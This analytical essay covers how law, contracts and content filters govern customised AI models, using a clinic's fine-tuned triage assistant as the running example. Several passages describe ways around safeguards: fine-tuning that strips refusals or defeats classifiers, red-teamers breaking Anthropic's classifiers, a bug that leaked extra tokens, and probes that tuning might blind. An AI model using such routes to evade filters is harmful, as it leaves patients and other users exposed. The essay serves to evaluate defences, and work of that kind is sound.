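Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for when it assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) warns that businesses may become providers if they configure or fine-tune a general-purpose model for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. A clinic could therefore become a provider by writing instructions for such a use, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

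Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet quality standards for training and test data, keep technical documentation and show that the system complies. Many of the data checks and medical tests the clinic ought to do anyway would then become legal requirements. Small and medium-sized companies can submit simpler documentation but must still meet the required level of protection.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the text that Parliament adopted in June 2026, included in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.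 A private clinic that introduced its triage system in early 2027 would therefore need to know whether retraining it in 2028 counted as a significant change, and there is no one-third rule to settle that.

### What the original provider still owes

A new provider may depend on information that only the original provider has. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is meant to address this. When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer responsible for it as a provider but must cooperate with the new one. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

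The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly forbidding customers to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never meant its product for medical use, but it could leave a clinic that ignores the restriction with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs. Clinics should therefore read the restrictions before they start training.

A general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep the original system out of the high-risk category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a provider must also exclude those uses consistently in its documentation, examples and marketing. If it advertises a chatbot for hospital triage but forbids medical use in its terms, regulators can disregard the ban. The draft concerns classification, so it is less certain that the same standard applies to the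 exemption from cooperation.

The Commission also has to publish guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility among the companies behind a system. Paul, Weiss expected them in the second or third quarter of 2026, and Mayer Brown did not mention them in its 30 July survey of new guidance. A company in the clinic's position should check whether they have appeared since, because they could settle how much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

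### The EU ban on abusive sexual imagery

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. This prohibition applies to modified systems regardless of their training compute.

A provider breaks the prohibition by offering a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the prohibition if the system would foreseeably produce the material repeatedly without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse. A user breaks the prohibition only by using a system to make this material. Getting such an image by accident does not break it, nor does using a poorly protected system for something lawful.

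The rule on intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio and "similar material", and Mayer Brown also describes it as a ban on images, video and audio. The rule on child sexual abuse material uses definitions from a 2011 directive that concern visual depictions and live performances. A clinic's text-only assistant is therefore very unlikely to fall under either rule, though other laws, including criminal law, may still apply to text. Medical images made with the patient's consent remain lawful.

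The European Union makes clear in Recital 12, part of the explanatory introduction to the law, that content filters are only one way to comply. The recital lists these possible safeguards:

- cleaning the data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on output
- guardrails that check prompts while the system runs
- content classification and filtering
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
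- a procedure for reporting material and acting on the reports

A provider does not have to adopt all eight measures, but those it adopts should match the state of the art. They should also demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when people try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. A provider with a very good filter might therefore need few other measures to comply, but it would need evidence that the filter works and a way to correct the failures people report.

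The rule's effect on customised models depends largely on what counts as "significant technical modification". If fine-tuning always counts, the developer of an open-weight image model would not break the rule merely because someone else could fine-tune the model to produce abusive images. Fine-tuning changes the weights and takes some data and skill, which supports this reading, but it can also be cheap and quick, and hosted services do most of the technical work. The regulation does not define the threshold, although it makes a developer's release strategy, including open-source release, a factor in what corrections are reasonable.

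The fine-tuner's position is clearer. Anyone who trains an image model to make this material and offers the resulting system in the EU is offering it for a prohibited purpose, even if the training took only a few minutes. This closes an important gap in the one-third rule for two kinds of serious harm, although regulators would still have to find that person.

### State laws in California and New York

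California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, targets companies that develop "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting its training into stages. A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of such a model, which can include one it has fine-tuned itself.

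An ordinary customer would not count as a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on the computing that the company itself has used or intends to use. The 10-million-token job would fall short of the computing threshold by a factor of about 24 million. The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on companies that develop the largest models, and New York amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Neither law is likely to apply to the clinic's tuned model. Their application is less clear for a company that spends heavily on further training a frontier model it did not develop. It could take a court ruling or official guidance to settle how much of the original developer's computing counts towards that company's total.

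### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

The EU and the two states have placed most of their duties for models on the original developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether this is enough, focusing on the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building tools around it.

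The main argument for directly regulating developers who modify models is that they can remove safeguards the law required of earlier developers. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about chemical weapons and a modifier removes the refusals, the original developer's compliance no longer protects against that misuse. The original developer also can't foresee every modification. Direct rules could require modifiers to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents, and would let a regulator step in when the original safeguards fail.

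However, downstream developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to large corporations in many countries. One set of rules would fit them badly and burden small companies the most. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to find the risks they have created. The clinic, for example, can test its model's medical replies but has no sensible way to test for chemical weapons knowledge.

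Another option is to make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, for instance by limiting what customers can change. These developers are fewer and better funded than modifiers. But they may restrict harmless changes too, and the regulator might have no power over a modifier who gets past the restrictions.

Governments could also impose no new duties on modifiers, and instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies to them. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation, so it could encourage companies to take care without a new system of approvals. But a claim usually comes after the harm, and is little use against someone who is anonymous or unable to pay.

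Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and those who modify their models. They also recommend that any regulation of original developers include some duties to reduce the risks of modification. They would add direct rules for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider keeps control of the model. It is less convincing for downloaded weights, because the safeguards developers build in before release do not reliably survive further training. Direct rules would at least reach companies that publish or sell modified models under their own names.

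If lawmakers regulate modifiers, they will need a better trigger than computing power. They could require action when a modified version of a very capable model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original. This test would catch many small runs that the one-third rule misses, and a hosted provider could run it automatically. It could miss emergent misalignment, which can leave refusals mostly intact. Lawmakers would probably also need a trigger based on the product's purpose, like the high-risk rules, which would catch the clinic's triage system but not a general-purpose model with its refusals removed.

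### What contracts add

Contracts can settle practical matters that the law leaves open. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the model is free. It is hard to see how a developer whose model has millions of downloads a month could sign an agreement with everyone who uses it in a high-risk system.

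Even where the law does not require it, the clinic would want its contract with a fine-tuning provider to cover:

- who tests the tuned model, and whether the clinic can see the results
- how much notice the provider gives before it changes or retires the base model
- how quickly each side reports a dangerous fault to the other
- who may read patients' messages during an investigation
- who pays if a fault in the base model causes harm

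A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The provider can promise to reimburse the clinic for a fine, where the law allows this, but the clinic still answers to the regulator. The two companies also cannot sign away a patient's right to compensation. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and can treat a company that substantially modifies it as its manufacturer. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient who suffers harm may have a claim against the modifier regardless of its contract with the original developer.

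Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A hospital group may be able to negotiate test results and long notice periods, while a village clinic will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms. If the clinic downloads a model, its only contract may be a licence that disclaims any warranty. It could then hire a company to install, test and maintain the system under a proper contract, or bear the cost of any failure itself.

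## Whether strong default content filters can replace the other measures

A small clinic may not have time to vet data, test models, control access and negotiate contracts, so it might reasonably ask whether it could skip most of this work and rely on the content filter its provider already runs. Much of the harm that a customised model can do involves no text that a general-purpose filter would block, however accurate the filter is. Relying on the filter still has some merit, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals but does not change a separate filter.

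### One message and its reply

Suppose a patient tells the clinic that he has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend died, and asks for help. By default, Microsoft checks both his message and the model's answer for hate and unfairness, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Classifiers rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The default threshold is medium, so text rated low passes and anything higher does not. For self-harm, the levels work roughly like this:

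| Severity | Examples from Microsoft's definitions | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Medical information, statistics, first aid | Passes |
| Low | Personal experiences, including seeking professional help | Passes |
| Medium | Wishes or personal experiences concerning suicide; seeking or giving advice on self-harm | Blocked |
| High | Instructions for suicide, or praise of it | Blocked |

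Personal experiences appear at both low and medium severity, so a small difference in how the classifier rates this patient's message could determine whether the model answers it. If Microsoft blocks the message or the answer, the clinic's software receives an error code or a notice that the filter stopped the reply, along with the content category that triggered the block.

Other classifiers check prompts for attempts to override the model's instructions, and answers for known copyrighted text or code, and return a yes or no. Microsoft estimates that each point where it checks text adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, a delay too short for patients to notice. In a conversation of several messages, the prompt checks for the four harm categories cover only the user's latest message.

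Microsoft trained and tested these four classifiers in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A clinic with many Polish-speaking patients would have to do its own testing in Polish. Microsoft's overview of guardrails also confusingly calls the "Low" threshold the least restrictive and "High" the most. By the overview's own description, "Low" blocks content of low severity and above, while "High" blocks only high-severity content. An administrator who chose "High" to be careful would get the weakest filter available without special approval.

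A polite reply that tells another patient to double a missed dose would probably be rated safe on all four measures. No filter setting would then block it, because Microsoft does not let customers filter text rated safe.

### What people mean by a strong filter

The clinic could make Microsoft's filter stricter by lowering the self-harm threshold from medium to low severity, so that it also blocks milder text. But this would block messages from patients who describe past self-harm and ask for help.

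An accurate filter catches a large share of harmful text at a given false positive rate. With the same classifier, a stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text, so strictness alone is a poor measure of how well a filter tells the two apart.

Filters also differ in how accurate they remain when people deliberately try to evade them. A filter's score on ordinary conversations is a poor guide to this.

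Finally, filters differ in the range of harms they are built to detect. This is usually the biggest problem for a customised model, as a short calculation shows. Let *c* be the share of a model's possible harm that falls within the filter's categories, and *s* the share of that harm that the filter detects. If it catches nothing outside its categories, then

missed harm = 1 − *c* × *s*

| Coverage *c* | Missed at 90% detection | Missed at 99% detection |
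|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 40.6% |
| 80% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 6.0% |

At 60% coverage, improving detection from 90% to 99% removes only about an eighth of the missed harm. Even a perfect classifier would miss 40% of the harm. Extending coverage to 80% with the original classifier would reduce missed harm far more.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured *c* for a medical assistant, and it probably differs a lot between uses. Fine-tuning can also lower *c*, because a model that has learned to write insecure code or give bad medical advice causes more harm outside the filter's categories. An unchanged filter would then miss a larger share of the total harm.

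### The case for relying on the filter

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, separates safeguards inside the model from those on the provider's platform. Someone who fine-tunes a model can train away its refusals, but can't change a separate classifier, an account limit or the provider's power to suspend them unless they also control the platform.

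A single filter also protects every customer equally. Customers have tuned too many models for anyone to examine each one closely, but a provider can put thousands of hours into testing one classifier. If someone finds a weakness, one update protects all the tuned models.

Filters are also attractive in practice because they check what the model writes, so nobody has to predict from a training file what the model will learn. If the filter were good enough, Microsoft would not need to reject a harmless file because it mentions violence, and the clinic would not need to let a reviewer read its patients' messages.

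This is a good argument for having a filter, but fine-tuning leaves the classifier unchanged while changing the text it has to classify. The provider will have tested the classifier mostly on answers from its own models, and a tuned model's bad answers may look quite different. *Beyond Training* itself rates output filtering as inadequate against a highly capable customer who tunes a model to evade it, and argues that the provider then needs to verify which model is running. Verification would confirm that the clinic is using the version it tested, but testing would still be needed to show that this version is safe.

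### How good a filter can be

The most thoroughly tested filters in the public literature are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop people using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, which Anthropic uses to train two classifiers.

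One classifier reads the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and stops the model as soon as the score passes a threshold, so the user can read the answer as it is generated. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting real conversations.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for each successful report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to find one approach that would extract answers to ten dangerous questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an approach that drew out at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on all ten. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a real product.

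An improved version, covering chemical weapons, was far more practical. In automated tests on attack types that Anthropic had kept out of the training data, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the filter might inconvenience a pharmacy more than the average suggests.

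*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtering method that needs much less computation. Its classifiers judge each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless in isolation. The first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations, which takes very little computation. It checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

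When the probe sends an exchange on, the final score combines both stages:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The complete system uses 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. The rebuilt version refused 0.073%, so most of the drop from the original design's 0.38% probably comes from changes other than the new design. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

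In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an approach that gets at least half of an unprotected model's detail on more than five of eight questions. No approach worked on all eight. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in that many attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one. The new system is therefore probably harder to evade, but one discovery is too few to show by how much. Experts working outside the bounty programme had also completely broken an intermediate design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

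These are impressive results for a narrow set of harms. They provide little evidence about how well Microsoft's general classifiers work, and none about missed doses. They also come from Anthropic, which built the systems and organised the tests.

Neither study tested models that customers had fine-tuned. The classifiers protected Anthropic's own versions of Claude. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) tested safety classifiers against maliciously fine-tuned models and found the classifiers vulnerable, although it notes that unrestricted fine-tuning is not yet available for the most capable models.

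The 2026 design also weakens the claim that fine-tuning can't affect a hosted filter. Its first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. If the probe missed a harmful exchange as a result, the larger classifier would never receive it. Anthropic could retrain the probe for each tuned model, or send every exchange to the larger classifier and lose much of the compute saving. Youstra and colleagues' probes did work on tuned models when the training data included suitable examples, so the problem may be solvable, but this would need testing.

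### Harm that looks harmless

A filter for hate or violence would not catch the bad advice in the urgent-care experiment or insecure code that appears to work.

Supporters of filters can reply that the categories are not fixed. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), several newer filter models, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Nemotron-3.5-Safety, accept a policy written by whoever deploys them. The clinic could write a rule that flags any reply telling a patient with chest pain to wait. Microsoft's groundedness detection, a preview feature, checks answers against supplied documents and might catch a dose that contradicts the clinic's leaflet.

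The clinic should consider both. But a filter with the clinic's own medical rules is no longer a default filter, and the clinic must test it on the same emergencies it would use to test the model. The filter would also catch only the faults that someone had thought to write a rule for. A nurse reading the training data might notice that it contains no examples of strokes, but that gap would be hard to turn into a rule about individual replies.

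A filter may also lack the context needed to tell whether an answer is safe. "Take one tablet with food" may be right for one patient but dangerous for another who is allergic to the drug. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers reduce this problem by reading the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in them about half as often as when separate classifiers read the prompt and the answer, although this comparison rests on only two discoveries. The allergy may still be in a medical record outside the conversation. The clinic could give the filter access to the record, with some loss of privacy, but the filter would then need enough medical knowledge to use it.

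Some harms appear only across many replies. Suppose a clinic's model offers same-day appointments to 80% of men and 70% of women who describe the same symptoms. Each reply might be defensible on its own, so a filter that judges replies one at a time could let them all through. The clinic would need about 300 comparable messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. A classifier can score all those replies automatically, but someone still has to monitor the system by keeping the replies, comparing the groups and acting on the result.

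### Actions, loosened settings and copied weights

An agent's command to cancel the wrong appointment may contain just a date and a patient number, and filters that check only prompts and final answers would miss it.

Microsoft has begun to address this. As of June 2026, a preview feature could check what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but only for agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. Another preview feature, task adherence, is meant to catch actions that depart from the user's request. During guided set-up, Microsoft asks customers what their agent does and recommends task adherence to some of them.

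An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If the clinic gives the agent its own guardrail but forgets to include checks on tool calls, Microsoft won't scan those calls, even though the clinic may think the model's guardrail still applies.

Even with a perfect check on the agent's actions, the clinic would still have to decide what the agent is allowed to do. A request to cancel every appointment on Friday might come from a manager closing the clinic for repairs or from someone with a stolen password. The check could confirm that the agent did what the user asked, but only permissions can determine whether the user was allowed to ask for it.

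Customers can also choose to weaken their filters, and only some changes need Microsoft's approval. Microsoft lets a program specify a different guardrail for a single request, which overrides the one on the deployment. A developer might specify a looser guardrail for a test and forget to remove the instruction.

Microsoft offers a partial solution in policies that set minimum guardrails across all or part of an organisation's subscription. Most users can't create these policies, so a central administrator can use them to stop one team from weakening the filter by accident. This works well if the organisation wants to be careful. If it has a good reason for a looser filter, such as handling messages from suicidal patients, it needs other protection for that deployment. If the organisation itself intends misuse, the provider must rely on vetting and monitoring.

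A hosted filter does not screen the outputs of a model whose weights a customer runs elsewhere, and the customer can remove any filter supplied with those weights. Anyone who wants to rely on filters therefore has to argue that providers should keep their most capable models, and the tuned versions, on their own servers. That policy may be justified, but it is a form of access control, so the filters would depend on one of the measures they were supposed to replace.

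### When layers fail together

If no single measure is enough, using several seems the obvious answer. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful replies and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both miss

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

If everything the better layer misses also gets past the other, both miss 5%, and the second layer adds nothing. Between these cases, with miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation ρ between the failures, the joint rate is

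*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

| Relation between the failures | Harmful replies that pass both layers |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Complete overlap | 5% |

A moderate correlation makes the combination about five times worse than simple multiplication would give. Microsoft's layers probably overlap for some harms, because its data check, release test and default filter all cover the same four categories. A polite instruction to double a dose could pass all three because it falls outside those categories. Having one nurse read a sample of replies would help the clinic more than adding a fourth check for violence.

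Cunningham and colleagues' work offers some evidence that layers of different kinds combine better than layers of the same kind. On attacks, their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though one of those classifiers needed more computation than a probe.

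A single software fault can make several layers fail at once. During the 2025 tests, one report seemed to show a complete bypass of the prototype. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens. Any other layer that relied on the same software to stop an answer would have failed too.

Researchers have already used fine-tuning to defeat data screening, model tests and output classifiers together. Adding layers therefore does not guarantee protection, but it usually makes misuse harder, and the practical question is how much harder each layer makes it.

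The best way to find out is to add or remove layers one at a time. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No refusal training or classifiers | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on prompts | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on prompts and answers | 0.5% |

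The classifiers clearly accounted for most of the effect here. However, the first figure is low for a model with no safeguards, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The comparison also added the layers in only one order, so it gives no result for the answer classifier alone, or for both classifiers guarding a model without refusal training. The second result would be particularly useful because that setup resembles a model whose customer has trained its refusals away.

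No published experiment appears to have removed safeguards one at a time from customised models that also had a content filter. The closest is the auditing study by Egler and colleagues, who varied the auditor's tools but left monitoring during use to future work. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning, but their survey excludes attacks that work only through prompts, and none of its three stages includes a provider's filter on live traffic.

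A useful experiment would compare safeguards on several kinds of tuned model, including harmless ones, ones that lost their refusals by accident and ones tuned maliciously. A data check, a release test, a filter and monitoring can be combined in 16 ways, counting the case with none. For each combination, researchers could measure how much harm reaches users and how many honest customers and harmless messages it blocks. Providers could run this experiment most easily because they already use all four safeguards.

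### Whether the other measures could replace the filter

If the clinic has vetted its data, tested the model and limited access, it might also wonder whether to drop the filter, which may seem only to get in the way.

Dropping the filter would be a mistake for a chatbot that anyone can use. Vetting the clinic as a customer doesn't screen visitors to its website, who may try to get harmful answers from a model that the clinic trained in good faith. Tests can't cover everything those visitors might write. Refusal training isn't enough either. In Sharma and colleagues' automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against a Claude model that had refusal training but no classifiers.

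Monitoring can eventually identify such a visitor, but usually after the model has answered, whereas a filter can act within a fraction of a second. Sharma and colleagues still expect people to find weaknesses in their own classifiers. They recommend combining classifiers with monitoring for new attacks and rapid fixes for any weaknesses found.

The filter is less necessary when the model cannot write anything harmful. Suppose the clinic's model only labels patients' messages "urgent", "today" or "routine", and the surrounding software rejects any other output. A filter on the answers would have nothing harmful to block. A filter on the prompts could do damage by blocking a suicidal patient's message before the model can label it urgent. With the provider's approval, the clinic could reasonably turn off the self-harm filter for this one task. It would still need its emergency tests, because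 the model could label an emergency "routine", a potentially fatal error that a content filter would not detect.

### Where a default filter may be enough

Some uses need very little beyond the filter. If the clinic uses a hosted base model to help write its staff newsletter, the model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse, and it has no access to tools or patients' records. An editor reads every draft, and the worst likely mistake is an embarrassing sentence or a wrong date for an event. Default filters are designed to catch offensive language. The provider's ordinary terms and abuse monitoring still apply, but a formal evaluation of the model would not be worthwhile.

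Light fine-tuning need not change this. A bakery might tune a hosted model on 200 of its own product descriptions so that new ones match its style. OpenAI or Microsoft would automatically check the file and test the model, and the bakery could read a few dozen results and compare them with the base model's. After that, the default filter and an employee who reads each description before publication would probably be enough.

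The bakery would need to do more if it let the model answer customers' questions about allergens. Any default filter would pass "This cake contains no nuts" as harmless, but whether the sentence is true depends on the recipe.
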